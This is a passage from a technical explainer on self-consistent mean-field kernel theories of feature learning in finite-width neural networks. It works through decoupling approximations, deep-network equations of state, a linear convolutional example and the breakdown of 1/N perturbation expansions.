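For example, suppose two quantities with mean 10 take the values 10.3 and 9.8. Their product is 100.94. The first three terms give $98+103-100=101$, and the last term, the product of the fluctuations, is $0.3\times(-0.2)=-0.06$.

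*Mean-field decoupling* drops the product $\Delta A\,\Delta Q$. The kernel fluctuates little because it averages over $N$ neurons. The table $t_\mu t_\nu$ is not an average over neurons, and its fluctuations are small compared with its mean only if the output scaling $\chi$ is large.

Of the remaining terms, $A_{\mu\nu}Q_{\mu\nu}$ contains only hidden-layer variables, $t_\mu t_\nu\bar Q_{\mu\nu}$ contains only output variables, and $A_{\mu\nu}\bar Q_{\mu\nu}$ is a constant. The action is therefore a sum of a hidden-layer part and an output part, so the distribution factorizes over the two sets of variables.

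### One problem for each layer

The output problem is Gaussian process regression with the fixed kernel $\bar Q/\chi$ and noise $T/\chi$. Its mean prediction on the training inputs is $\bar f=\bar Q(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}y$, and it also fixes the average that the hidden layer needs:

$$A=\chi\,(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}-\chi^2\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

Inserting this into the hidden-layer problem makes all $N$ neurons independent, each with the distribution

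$$p(h)\;\propto\;\mathcal N\big(h;0,Q^{(0)}\big)\;\exp\Big(\frac{\chi}{2N}\big(\delta\cdot\phi(h)\big)^2-\frac1{2N}\,\phi(h)^{\top}(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}\phi(h)\Big).$$

The Gaussian is the neuron's prior. The first term in the exponent raises the probability of neurons whose activations correlate, positively or negatively, with the training errors. The second term lowers the probability of large activations, but is minor for large $\chi$. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also describes training as a reweighting of a single neuron's prior by a potential that the mean-field equations determine.

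The average of $\phi(h)\phi(h)^{\top}$ over this distribution must also equal the $\bar Q$ used to define it. The kernel and the errors determine each other, so one has to solve for both together. Physicists call such an equation *self-consistent*.

### The mean belongs to the trained network

The average in this requirement runs over trained neurons, whose distribution depends on the targets through $\delta$. Averaging over random neurons would give the infinite-width kernel, which does not depend on the targets. Seroussi and colleagues state that the kernels of a finite-width network concentrate around a self-consistent average that differs from the random one. Averaging over trained neurons removes the differences between networks trained on the same data and keeps the change they share.

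The decoupling also keeps the term $A_{\mu\nu}Q_{\mu\nu}$, which is linear in the kernel's fluctuation. This term is needed because replacing $Q$ by $\bar Q$ throughout the action would disconnect the hidden neurons from the output and return them to their prior. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* notes that this cruder expansion gives back the Gaussian process. That paper can still use it because it expands around a different mean, which already includes the effect of learning.

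The earlier linear network, with width 1000, 500 examples and an eigenvalue of 0.25 along the targets, shows why the equations have to be solved together. Training multiplies this eigenvalue by a factor $u$, and the decoupled equations at $T\to0$ give

$$u=\frac1{1-s},\qquad s=\frac{P}{N\lambda u^2}=\frac{2}{u^2}.$$

Suppose we calculate the feature-learning scale $s$ from the errors of an untrained kernel, $u=1$. Then $s=2$ and the formula gives $u=-1$, a negative variance. Solving for $u$ and $s$ together gives $u^2-u-2=0$, so $u=2$ and $s=0.5$. The kernel is twice its untrained value, the scaled error $\delta$ is halved, and the feedback is a quarter of the first estimate.

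Seroussi and colleagues found the same contradiction in a convolutional network trained on 1600 examples. If the errors are taken from the infinite-width network, the theory multiplies the weight variance along the relevant direction by $1/(1-633/C)$, where $C$ is the number of channels (the counterpart of the width). This factor is negative at 320 channels, but the self-consistent equations gave accurate predictions at both 320 and 640 channels. An expansion in $1/C$ fails here because the feature-learning scale, which depends on the number of examples, is not small even when $1/C$ is.

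However, the decoupling fixes the kernel and so leaves out the differences between trained networks. In the linear example with standard scaling, the decoupled output problem therefore gives the infinite-width variance and misses the extra variance that Li and Sompolinsky's theory predicts. Helias and colleagues also caution that neglecting the kernel's fluctuations can noticeably distort the predicted output statistics.

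### The equations for a deep network

In a deeper network, every hidden layer above the first gets auxiliary fields of its own. Neuron $i$ of layer $l+1$ has a list $m_i$, and the coupling to the layer below is $\frac12\sum_i m_i^{\top}Q^{(l)}m_i$. This time both partners are collective, since the sum over $i$ runs over a whole layer. Dropping the product of their fluctuations leaves independent neurons in every layer. A neuron of layer $l$, for $l<L$, has the distribution

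$$p\big(h^{(l)}\big)\propto\mathcal N\big(h^{(l)};0,\bar Q^{(l-1)}\big)\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,\phi(h^{(l)})^{\top}A^{(l+1)}\phi(h^{(l)})\Big),$$

$$A^{(l+1)}=\big(\bar Q^{(l)}\big)^{-1}\big(\bar Q^{(l)}-K^{(l+1)}\big)\big(\bar Q^{(l)}\big)^{-1}.$$

The feedback a layer receives from above depends on the gap between $K$ and $Q$ one layer up. If the layer above has learned nothing, $K^{(l+1)}=\bar Q^{(l)}$ and the feedback vanishes.

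Seroussi and colleagues then take the pre-activations of each layer to be Gaussian, which is exact for linear layers and an approximation for others. The result is a closed set of equations that they call *equations of state*, by analogy with the laws that relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. For equal widths, in the notation used here, two of them are familiar:

$$\bar f=\bar Q^{(L)}\big(\bar Q^{(L)}+TI\big)^{-1}y,\qquad \bar Q^{(l)}=\big\langle\phi(h)\phi(h)^{\top}\big\rangle_{h\sim\mathcal N(0,K^{(l)})}.$$

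These are the Gaussian process prediction and the step from pre-activations to activations. Neither contains the width, and both hold for an infinitely wide network. There, however, $K^{(l)}$ simply equals $\bar Q^{(l-1)}$. At finite width, two further equations replace that equality:

$$\big(K^{(l)}\big)^{-1}=\big(\bar Q^{(l-1)}\big)^{-1}+2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial K^{(l)}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(K^{(l+1)}\,\big\|\,\bar Q^{(l)}\big)\qquad(l<L),$$

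$$\big(K^{(L)}\big)^{-1}=\big(\bar Q^{(L-1)}\big)^{-1}-\frac1N\sum_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\chi\,\delta\delta^{\top}-\big(\bar Q^{(L)}+TI\big)^{-1}\Big]_{\mu\nu}\frac{\partial\bar Q^{(L)}_{\mu\nu}}{\partial K^{(L)}}.$$

The targets enter only at the top, through $\delta$, and reach the lower layers through the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(K\|Q)$ between Gaussians with covariances $K$ and $Q$. For $l<L$, the equation is equivalent to $K^{(l)}$ making the sum of two divergences stationary, so this kernel is a compromise between its two neighbours. One divergence measures how far layer $l$ departs from what the layer below would produce by chance, and the other measures how far layer $l+1$ departs from what layer $l$ would produce.

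In a linear network the compromise has a simple form. There $\bar Q^{(l)}=K^{(l)}$, and along the target direction the equation for $l<L$ reduces to

$$\big(K^{(l)}\big)^2=K^{(l-1)}K^{(l+1)},$$

with $K^{(0)}$ standing for the input kernel. Each eigenvalue is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues above and below it, so every layer amplifies the target direction by the same factor $r$. The top equation fixes the factor. In the example above, with $\chi=1$ and $T\to0$, it reads $r-1=2/r^L$.

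| Network | Factor per layer | Eigenvalue along the targets in successive layers, from 0.25 at the input |
|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| three hidden layers | 1.54 | 0.39, 0.60, 0.92 |

In the deeper network, the first layer learns as much as the third, relative to its input, although the targets affect it only through the two layers above. The exact averages differ somewhat from these values, as they did in the earlier comparison for one hidden layer.

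Seroussi and colleagues solved the equations numerically for a network with two hidden layers and 128-dimensional inputs. A teacher network with one neuron per hidden layer generated the targets for 1024 examples. They trained 20 networks in mean-field scaling and compared the training loss, the overlap of the errors with the targets, and the covariance of the first-layer weights with the predictions. All three approached the predictions as the width grew, though they still differed considerably from their infinite-width values. The largest eigenvalue of the weight covariance was two to three times its infinite-width value and corresponded to the teacher's weight vector. The other eigenvalues did not change, so the network had amplified the relevant direction without suppressing the irrelevant ones.

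The product form of the distribution can also be tested directly, because it implies that neurons are uncorrelated within a layer and across layers. Seroussi and colleagues measured these correlations in a five-layer convolutional network with 256 channels, trained on 2048 CIFAR-10 images, and found that most were of order $10^{-3}$.

Solving the equations for the network with two hidden layers took between several minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor. Ringel and colleagues warn of theories whose equations take more computation to solve than the network takes to train. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, earlier work with fully adaptive kernels covered networks with two to four hidden layers, while the paper's simpler theory reaches ten.

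### A forward pass and a backward pass

*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* derives the same equations by finding the most probable set of kernels given the targets. It replaces the logarithm of each link in the chain of kernels by its rate function and sets the derivative with respect to every kernel to zero. Each kernel then has a conjugate kernel $\tilde Q^{(l)}$, which measures how much a small change in $Q^{(l)}$ would raise the log probability of everything above it.

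The kernels propagate forwards:

$$\bar Q^{(l)}=\big\langle\phi(h)\phi(h)^{\top}\big\rangle_{l},\qquad \langle\,\cdot\,\rangle_l:\;\;p_l(h)\propto\mathcal N\big(h;0,\bar Q^{(l-1)}\big)\exp\Big(\tfrac1N\,\phi(h)^{\top}\tilde Q^{(l)}\phi(h)\Big).$$

The conjugate kernels propagate backwards. For two different inputs, and up to terms of order $1/N$,

$$\tilde Q^{(l)}_{\mu\nu}=\tilde Q^{(l+1)}_{\mu\nu}\,\big\langle\phi'(h_\mu)\,\phi'(h_\nu)\big\rangle_{l+1},\qquad \tilde Q^{(L)}=\tfrac12\Big[\chi\,\delta\delta^{\top}-\big(\bar Q^{(L)}+TI\big)^{-1}\Big].$$

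If all the conjugate kernels are zero, the forward pass is the infinite-width recursion. Otherwise one can start from that recursion, compute the mismatch at the output, pass it down through the layers, recompute the kernels on the way up, and repeat until nothing changes. This resembles backpropagation, except that the signal passed down is defined for pairs of training examples rather than single examples.

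Helias and colleagues give this signal a concrete meaning. For $\chi=1$, the top conjugate kernel satisfies

$$2T^2\,\tilde Q^{(L)}_{\mu\nu}=\big\langle(y_\mu-f_\mu)(y_\nu-f_\nu)\big\rangle\qquad(\mu\neq\nu).$$

The entry is positive and raises the similarity of two examples if their errors tend to have the same sign, and it lowers the similarity if the errors tend to have opposite signs.

In the worked example with one hidden layer of error-function neurons, $x_1$ has target $+1$ and $x_3$ has target $-1$. At $T=0.01$ the infinite-width kernel gives $\delta=(1.447,-1.447)$, and with $\chi=1$ the conjugate entry for the pair is $-1.65$. Their similarity, already $-0.216$, should therefore become more negative, which would help to separate them. The entries for each input with itself are $-0.28$, which slightly favours smaller activations. With $\chi=100$ the pair's entry is about $-105$ and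 the others are about $+103$, so the entries are nearly proportional to the target products $y_\mu y_\nu$. In a layer of 1000 neurons, raising $\chi$ from 1 to 100 increases the magnitude of the coefficient of $\phi(h_1)\phi(h_3)$ in the exponent from 0.003 to 0.2. These are first-pass values, and they shrink as the kernel adapts.

The forward and backward equations agree with the decoupled ones. Differentiating with respect to $Q^{(l)}$ gives, without further approximation,

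$$\tilde Q^{(l)}=\frac N2\,\big(\bar Q^{(l)}\big)^{-1}\big(K^{(l+1)}-\bar Q^{(l)}\big)\big(\bar Q^{(l)}\big)^{-1}=-\frac N2\,A^{(l+1)}.$$

The conjugate kernel is therefore the difference between $K$ and $Q$, expressed in different units. Ringel and colleagues also note that the two derivations give the same result. Both are inaccurate in the same way in the proportional limit, even though one describes its solution as a mean and the other as a most probable value.

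The two approaches differ in how they solve the equations for non-linear layers, where the tilted distribution $p_l$ is not Gaussian. Seroussi and colleagues replace $p_l$ by the closest Gaussian, while *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* expands to first order in the conjugate kernels. For linear layers $p_l$ is Gaussian, so neither step is necessary. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses this case and notes that a single matrix per layer then propagates both the kernel and its conjugate.

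### A linear convolutional network

A case that can be solved by hand shows how much adaptation can matter. Ringel and colleagues cut an input of $d$ entries into $N_w$ patches $x_1,\dots,x_{N_w}$ of $S$ entries each, so $d=N_wS$. The network has $C$ channels. Channel $c$ has one weight vector $w_c$, which it applies to every patch:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_{ic}\,(w_c\cdot x_i).$$

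Before training, the entries of $w_c$ have variance $1/S$ and the readout weights have variance $1/(\chi CN_w)$. The inputs are independent Gaussians with variance one. The targets come from a single-channel teacher, $y(x)=\sum_i a^*_i\,(w^*\cdot x_i)$, where $a^*$ and $w^*$ are unit vectors.

With infinitely many channels, the kernel is $x\cdot x'/d$. This is also the kernel of a fully connected linear network, so the limiting kernel does not depend on the patches. Ringel and colleagues report that Gaussian processes perform about 5 per cent worse than finite convolutional networks in careful comparisons.

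After training, the kernel depends on the covariance $\Sigma$ of a channel's weights:

$$\bar Q(x,x')=\frac1{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}x_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,x'_i.$$

Symmetry almost determines $\Sigma$. Rotating all the patches around $w^*$ changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor the targets, so on average over training sets the weights can have only two variances, $c$ along $w^*$ and another in every direction perpendicular to it. The remaining task is to find $c$.

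**The output problem.** Each function $w^*\cdot x_i$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda=c/N_w$. The target is a combination of these functions, so it has the same eigenvalue. On $P$ examples, the errors are then approximately

$$\delta_\mu=\frac{y_\mu}{P\lambda+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2}.$$

The effective noise $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ is $T$ plus a contribution from the many directions that $P$ examples cannot resolve. These directions act on the prediction like extra noise.

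**The weight problem.** With the minor term dropped, a single channel has the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac S2|w|^2+\frac{\chi}{2CN_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}\Big(\sum_{\mu=1}^P\delta_\mu\,w\cdot x_{\mu,i}\Big)^2\Big).$$

On average over training sets, $\sum_\mu y_\mu x_{\mu,i}$ equals $P\,a_i^*w^*$. The inner sum is therefore $a_i^*\,(w\cdot w^*)/(\lambda+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P)$. Squaring it and adding up the patches, with $\sum_i(a_i^*)^2=1$, leaves

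$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac S2|w|^2+\frac{\chi}{2CN_w}\,\frac{(w\cdot w^*)^2}{(\lambda+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P)^2}\Big).$$

This is a Gaussian. At right angles to $w^*$ the second term is absent and the variance stays at $1/S$. Along $w^*$ the inverse variance is

$$\frac1c=S-\frac{\chi}{CN_w}\,\frac1{\big(c/N_w+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P\big)^2}.$$

**The self-consistent solution.** If the network has learned the target well, $c/N_w$ is much larger than $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P$, which can be dropped. The equation becomes $1/c=S-\chi N_w/(Cc^2)$, and multiplying by $c^2/S$ gives

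$$c^2-\frac cS-\frac{\chi N_w}{CS}=0.$$

For $S=50$, $N_w=10$, $C=1000$ and $\chi=100$, this is $c^2-0.02\,c-0.02=0$. The positive solution is $c\approx0.152$, compared with 0.02 in each of the 49 other directions, so training has amplified the variance along the teacher's weights 7.6 times. Setting $1/(1-s)=7.6$ gives a feature-learning scale of $s\approx0.87$.

### How many examples the network needs

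In the output problem, the network learns the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P}$$

of the target, so it needs roughly $P\approx\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/\lambda$ examples to make real progress. For targets with little noise, $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ starts near 1, the sum of all the kernel's eigenvalues. The fixed kernel has $\lambda=1/d$, which calls for about $d$ examples, or 500 here. The adapted kernel has $\lambda=0.152/10$, which calls for about 66. These numbers indicate scale only, since $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ itself changes with $P$.

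The more interesting question is how the requirement grows with the size of the problem. Let $S$, $N_w$ and $C$ grow in the same proportion while $\chi$ stays fixed. For large $S$ the middle term of the quadratic equation becomes negligible, so

$$c\approx\sqrt{\frac{\chi N_w}{CS}},\qquad \lambda=\frac c{N_w}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{N_wSC}},\qquad P\sim\frac1\lambda\approx\sqrt{\frac{N_wSC}{\chi}}.$$

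Since $N_wS=d$ and $C$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the estimated number of examples for the adapted kernel grows as $\sqrt{d\cdot d^{1/2}}=d^{3/4}$, whereas the fixed kernel needs a number proportional to $d$. If all three sizes become four times as large, $d$ rises from 500 to 8000. The fixed kernel then needs 16 times as many examples, but the estimate for the adapted kernel rises from 66 to about 550, a factor of 8.3.

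Ringel and colleagues tested this on trained networks with $\chi=100$, $N_w=10\alpha$, $S=50\alpha$ and $C=1000\alpha$ for several values of $\alpha$, measuring the learned fraction of the target as $P$ increased. For every $\alpha$, the networks learned the target at a number of examples proportional to $d^{3/4}$, in agreement with the adapted kernel and not with the Gaussian process. The test favours the theory in that the teacher has the same patch structure as the trained network. But the theory still had to predict the exponent, which no rescaling of a fixed kernel would produce.

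A stronger output scaling improves the exponent further. If $\chi=C$ and $N_w=S$, the quadratic equation gives $c\approx1$ and $\lambda\approx1/N_w$, so about $\sqrt d$ examples suffice. The number of unknowns in the teacher also grows as $\sqrt d$, since $w^*$ and $a^*$ together have $S+N_w$ entries.

The gain depends on sharing weights between patches. With one patch the network is fully connected, and Ringel and colleagues point out that it does no better on a linear target than its infinite-width limit. The sum $\sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu$ still contains $w^*$, but chance contributions from the other directions outweigh it until $P$ exceeds $d$. The kernel grows along the network's imperfect estimate of the target, and this growth doesn't change the prediction. In the convolutional network, all the patches influence the same weight vector. Their combined signal reveals $w^*$ with far fewer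 examples, and amplifying $w^*$ then makes the target easier to learn on every patch.

Replacing the linear activation with the error function changes little at moderate $\chi$. Ringel and colleagues calculate that the feedback term in the weight distribution is multiplied by $4/(3\pi)\approx0.42$ and the exponent remains $3/4$. Seroussi and colleagues had already tested a network of this type in standard scaling, with 20 patches of 64 entries and 800 or 1600 examples. As they reduced the number of channels, the root-mean-square test error fell to about half that of the Gaussian process, and their predictions still matched the trained networks.

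## When the replacement holds: width, data and output scale

The convolutional network in the last example followed the mean-kernel equations even in standard scaling, whereas the fully connected linear network followed them only roughly. The difference arises because the derivation discards a product of two fluctuations wherever one layer meets the next. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* states the assumption behind such theories: a kernel's fluctuations are much smaller than its self-consistent mean, so the theory keeps only terms linear in them. How accurate this approximation is depends on the width, the output size, the number of examples and the depth.

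### Width

Between two hidden layers, the discarded term is a product of two deviations, each of an average over neurons from its mean. Each relative deviation is about $1/\sqrt N$, so the product is smaller than the remaining terms by a factor of order $1/N$. Seroussi and colleagues use this argument to justify their treatment of the hidden layers.

A finite network differs from the infinite one when its kernels shift, the kernels $K$ and $Q$ of neighbouring layers stop matching, neurons become correlated, or pre-activations stop being Gaussian. The theory follows the shift and the mismatch to all orders but neglects the correlations between neurons, because many examples push a kernel in the same direction and nothing comparable builds up the correlations.

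The evidence for weak correlations is a little weaker than the small measured values suggest. In the five-layer convolutional network, Seroussi and colleagues estimated the correlation between channels of the same layer from 25 trained networks, so the estimate for a single pair has a statistical error of about 0.2. Only the average over pairs is well determined, and positive and negative correlations could cancel in it. The correlations between layers support the decoupling better, since none exceeded 0.015 in size and the errors were 0.005 to 0.01.

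The $1/N$ estimate also applies only to individual kernel entries. When $P$ is comparable to $N$, each entry converges to its mean but the matrix as a whole does not. The combined effect of many entries can then introduce a factor of $P/N$, as it does at the output.

### Output scale

The network has a single output, so the products $t_\mu t_\nu$ of its auxiliary fields are not averages over neurons. Their mean $A$ combines a signal from the training errors, $-\chi^2\delta\delta^{\top}$, with the spread of $t$ around its mean, $\chi(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}$. For given errors, the spread is of order $1/\chi$ relative to the signal, so no large parameter suppresses it when $\chi=1$.

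For a linear top layer in standard scaling, Seroussi and colleagues calculated what the discarded product does to the error signal $\delta$. Let $G=(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}\bar Q$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda/(\lambda+T)$ are close to 1 in directions that stand out from the noise and close to 0 in the others. The leading correction is

$$\delta\;\to\;\delta+\frac1N\Big(\mathrm{Tr}(G)\,G\delta+2\,G^2\delta\Big).$$

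The trace of $G$ roughly counts the directions that the network can learn. At $T\to0$ it equals $P$, and the relative correction is about $P/N$. This is the first-order term in the expansion of $1/(1-P/N)$, the factor by which the average inverse kernel of a linear network exceeds its infinite-width value. Noise reduces the correction, because the eigenvalues of real kernels usually decay quickly and only some of them exceed $T$.

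Seroussi and colleagues ran preliminary checks on fully connected networks in standard scaling, using a teacher network and noise variances up to 0.01, and found that the corrections became large as soon as feature learning began. They expect the theory to hold if the targets lie mostly along kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, but they left that case for later work.

Scaling down the output improves matters. If the noise stays the same, a smaller output pushes kernel eigenvalues below the noise, and their estimate of the correction falls as $1/\chi^2$. If the noise falls together with the output, so that the network still fits its targets, the gain is slower. The linear example with width 1000, 500 examples and an eigenvalue of 0.25 along the targets can be solved in the proportional limit. The mean-kernel equations amplify this eigenvalue by a factor $u$ with

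$$u=1+\frac{2\chi}{u}.$$

In the full solution, the effective kernel has a scale $v$ with $v=1-\frac PN+\frac{2\chi}{v}$, and the averaged kernel grows by $v+P/N$ along the targets.

| Output scaling $\chi$ | Growth along the targets, mean-kernel equations | Growth along the targets, full solution | Output variance, full solution relative to mean-kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.7 |
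| 10 | 5.00 | 5.23 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 14.65 | 14.89 | 14.4 |
| 1000 | 45.22 | 45.47 | 45.0 |

The error in the kernel falls from 8.5 per cent at $\chi=1$ to 0.5 per cent at $\chi=1000$. It falls only as $1/\sqrt\chi$ because the network adapts. As the kernel grows, the network's errors shrink, and so does the signal that has to outweigh the spread.

The last column is for an input orthogonal to all the training inputs. For this input, the relative error of the mean-kernel equations grows as the output is scaled down. The equations predict that the variance falls as $1/\chi$, but each trained network has its own kernel, and the differences this causes between predictions fall more slowly. Ringel and colleagues likewise warn that mean-field equations which predict the average output well may not predict its variance. The argument for scaling down the output therefore applies to the kernel and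 the average prediction, but not to the variance.

### The corrections under standard scaling

*From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory for one hidden layer that covers standard scaling, mean-field scaling and everything in between. The readout weights have variance proportional to $1/N^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma=1$ is standard scaling and $\gamma=2$ is mean-field scaling, and the noise variance scales as $N^{1-\gamma}$.

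The method expands around the mean outputs. The lowest order, called the saddle-point approximation, keeps only the dominant configuration, which solves a self-consistent equation for the training errors. The next order, the one-loop correction, adds the effect of small Gaussian fluctuations around that configuration. In mean-field scaling, the saddle point is enough. In standard scaling, the one-loop correction is comparable in size to the effects being predicted, so leaving it out gives wrong predictions for the errors.

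They tested this on a linearly separable task with 80 training examples, 100 hidden neurons and 200-dimensional inputs. As $\gamma$ went from 1 to 2, matching the training and test errors required the correction at the standard end but not at the mean-field end. In mean-field scaling, they also compared the predicted and measured errors on each training input and each of 1000 test inputs. The saddle-point predictions matched the measurements, but those of the infinite-width Gaussian process did not. Networks with error-function activations gave similar results to linear ones.

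The test is a fair one because $P/N=0.8$ is well inside the regime where the correction should matter. It uses only one hidden layer, however, so it does not show how the corrections build up with depth. It also shows that theory can still describe a trained network under standard scaling, where the mean kernel alone is insufficient, by including the kernel's leading fluctuations.

### Why convolutional networks tolerate standard scaling

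In a convolutional network the readout adds up contributions from $N_w$ patches as well as from $C$ channels. If the patches are roughly independent, this averages the kernel further, much as if the network had $N_w$ times as many channels. Seroussi and colleagues estimate the relative correction at the output as

$$\frac{1}{C\,N_w}\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)\;\le\;\frac{P}{C\,N_w}.$$

The two-layer test had 20 patches, 1600 examples and 320 channels. $P/C$ is therefore 5, which would rule out the theory for a fully connected network of that width, but $P/(CN_w)$ is 0.25, and the noise lowers the true value further. The derivation assumes that flipping the sign of one patch leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that all patches are statistically alike. Both assumptions hold for the test's random Gaussian inputs. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated, so the effective number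 of patches in a photograph should be smaller than the actual number.

### The feature-learning scale

The corrections so far are errors of the theory. A different number measures how much the network learns, the feature-learning scale

$$s=\frac{\chi}{N}\,\delta^{\top}Q\,\delta.$$

Here $Q$ is the activation kernel of the layer below, and a linear top layer amplifies its kernel along the errors by $1/(1-s)$.

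Suppose the errors lie along directions where $Q$ has eigenvalue $\Lambda$, and let $E$ be the mean squared training error. Then $\delta^{\top}\delta=PE/T^2$ and

$$s\approx\chi\,\frac{P}{N}\,\frac{\Lambda E}{T^2}.$$

The leading eigenvalues of a $P\times P$ kernel grow in proportion to $P$, since each one sums contributions from all the examples. So $s$ contains a factor of $P^2/N$ and can be of order one even when $1/N$ is negligible. Each pair of examples shifts the kernel by an amount of order $1/N$, and 1600 examples form more than a million pairs whose shifts agree in sign with the products of their errors. In the linear example with $\chi=1$, $1/N$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.5.

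The errors $E$ can cancel this advantage. Seroussi and colleagues plotted the width at which $s$ reaches 1 as the number of examples grows. For convolutional networks in standard scaling and fully connected networks in mean-field scaling, the crossover is at large widths, where the decoupling is reliable. For fully connected networks in standard scaling, it is at widths of order one, where the decoupling has already failed. The infinite-width network fits such a target so well that it leaves almost no error to drive the hidden layers.

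Their fully connected test therefore used mean-field scaling, where the largest eigenvalue of the first-layer weight covariance was two to three times its infinite-width value. Each network trained for seven million passes through the data, and samples came from the last million. For a similar problem in standard scaling, with 64 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, the equations give a largest eigenvalue of 0.0326, 4 per cent above the infinite-width value of 0.0313.

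Reducing the output thus helps twice. It makes $\delta$ larger, which raises $s$, and it suppresses the fluctuations at the output.

### Why an expansion in 1/N fails

An obvious alternative to self-consistent equations is to start from the infinite-width network and add corrections in powers of $1/N$. Ringel and colleagues work out the leading correction to the average prediction. The part that involves feature learning is cubic in the infinite-width network's remaining error $\Delta$ and has the size

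$$\frac{P^2}{N}\,\Delta^3.$$

With $N$ fixed, this correction shrinks with more data only if $\Delta^2$ falls faster than $P^{-4/3}$. Ringel and colleagues cite measured decay exponents of about 1 in one regime and between 0.26 and 0.58 in another. These are all below 4/3, so more data makes the expansion worse. Practitioners often enlarge the network along with the dataset. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to $P$, then $N$ grows as $\sqrt P$, and with a decay exponent of 0.5 the correction still becomes 5.6 times as large for every tenfold increase in data.

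For a linear network with one hidden layer in standard scaling, the relative size of the correction is

$$\frac1N\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\,y_k^2}{(\lambda_k+T/P)^2},$$

up to a numerical constant, where $\lambda_k$ are the kernel's eigenvalues on the data distribution and $y_k$ the components of the target. The sum over $k$ is $\delta^{\top}Q\delta$ for the infinite-width network. So the expansion is really an expansion in $s$, with the errors taken from a network that has not learned any features. Typical widths are around 1000 for fully connected networks and 100 channels for convolutional ones, and Ringel and colleagues conclude that real networks rarely meet the requirement $P\ll N$.

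The two-layer convolutional test, which had a noise variance of 0.1, shows what this means in practice. If $\alpha$ is the ratio of the error signal to the target and $\lambda_\infty$ the infinite-width eigenvalue of the target, the feature-learning scale is

$$s=\frac{P^2\alpha^2\lambda_\infty}{C}.$$

With 1600 examples, $\lambda_\infty$ is 0.000796 and the infinite-width $\alpha$ is 0.558, so $s\approx633/C$. This gives the negative variance at 320 channels, which the self-consistent equations avoid. At 640 channels the same errors give $s=0.99$ and a weight variance along the teacher's weights that is 94 times its infinite-width value. Seroussi and colleagues conclude that a perturbative treatment needs far more than 633 channels.

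A strict expansion, which would never produce the factor $1/(1-s)$, behaves better only for wide networks. The table gives the growth of the weight variance along the teacher's direction. The calculation treats the directions that the network cannot resolve as a fixed amount of extra noise, chosen to reproduce $\alpha=0.558$ at infinite width.

| Channels | First order in $1/C$ | Second order | Third order | Variance and errors solved together |
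|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6400 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 640 | 1.99 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| 320 | 2.98 | 1.33 | 3.43 | 2.25 |

At 640 channels, successive orders of the expansion converge slowly to the correct value. At 320 channels, they oscillate with growing amplitude, so adding terms does not help. The full equations matched the trained networks at both widths.

Seroussi and colleagues also tested their estimate that the term containing $(\bar Q+TI)^{-1}$ in these equations is negligible. Leaving the term out raised their measure of the training error from 0.377 to 0.384 for 800 examples and 80 channels, and from 0.370 to 0.375 for 1600 examples and 640 channels.

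Rubin and colleagues instead expand in fluctuations around the self-consistent mean outputs. This is equivalent to summing infinitely many terms of the ordinary series, so it can describe abrupt transitions that no finite number of those terms would reveal. Low-order perturbation theory is still useful for deciding how to rescale training settings when a network grows. According to Ringel and colleagues, it works well for this even in networks far outside its range of validity, and nobody has yet explained why.

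### Differences between training sets

The mean-kernel equations are written for a fixed training set, so in principle they need no assumption about how the data were generated. To get a short formula, theorists assume a data distribution and replace sums over examples with averages over it. This is valid only if two training sets of the same size drawn from that distribution would give nearly the same result.

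For the convolutional network, the sum in question measures how well a weight vector $w$ lines up with the errors. A typical random $w$ of unit length has an overlap with the teacher's weights $w^*$ whose square is about $1/S$, where $S$ is the size of a patch. A finite training set adds a chance contribution. On average this contribution is the same for all directions of $w$, so it favours none of them. Only its variation matters, and after adding up the patches this is of order $\sqrt{N_w}/P$. The signal wins if

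$$P\gg\sqrt{N_w}\,S.$$

The test had 20 patches of 64 entries, and $\sqrt{20}\times64\approx286$, so 800 and 1600 examples exceed the threshold by factors of 2.8 and 5.6. These sample sizes are large enough for the replacement in the hidden layer but marginal elsewhere. When Seroussi and colleagues also replaced the final regression on the test set with a data-averaged formula and its leading correction, the result was off by 20 to 30 per cent, so they went back to computing that step numerically.

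With one patch, the condition is $P\gg S$, where $S$ is the whole input dimension. But with that many examples, a Gaussian process already learns a linear target. For 1600 examples in 64 dimensions, Seroussi and colleagues estimate a squared error signal of about $10^{-5}$, which leaves $s$ of order $1/C$. Data-averaging therefore becomes safe in a fully connected network only when the network no longer needs feature learning to fit such a target.

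### Depth

Each layer adds its own noise to the kernel, so a width that is large enough for two layers may be too small for fifty. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* treats the ratio of depth to width, $L/N$, as the parameter that controls how far a network is from its infinite-width limit.

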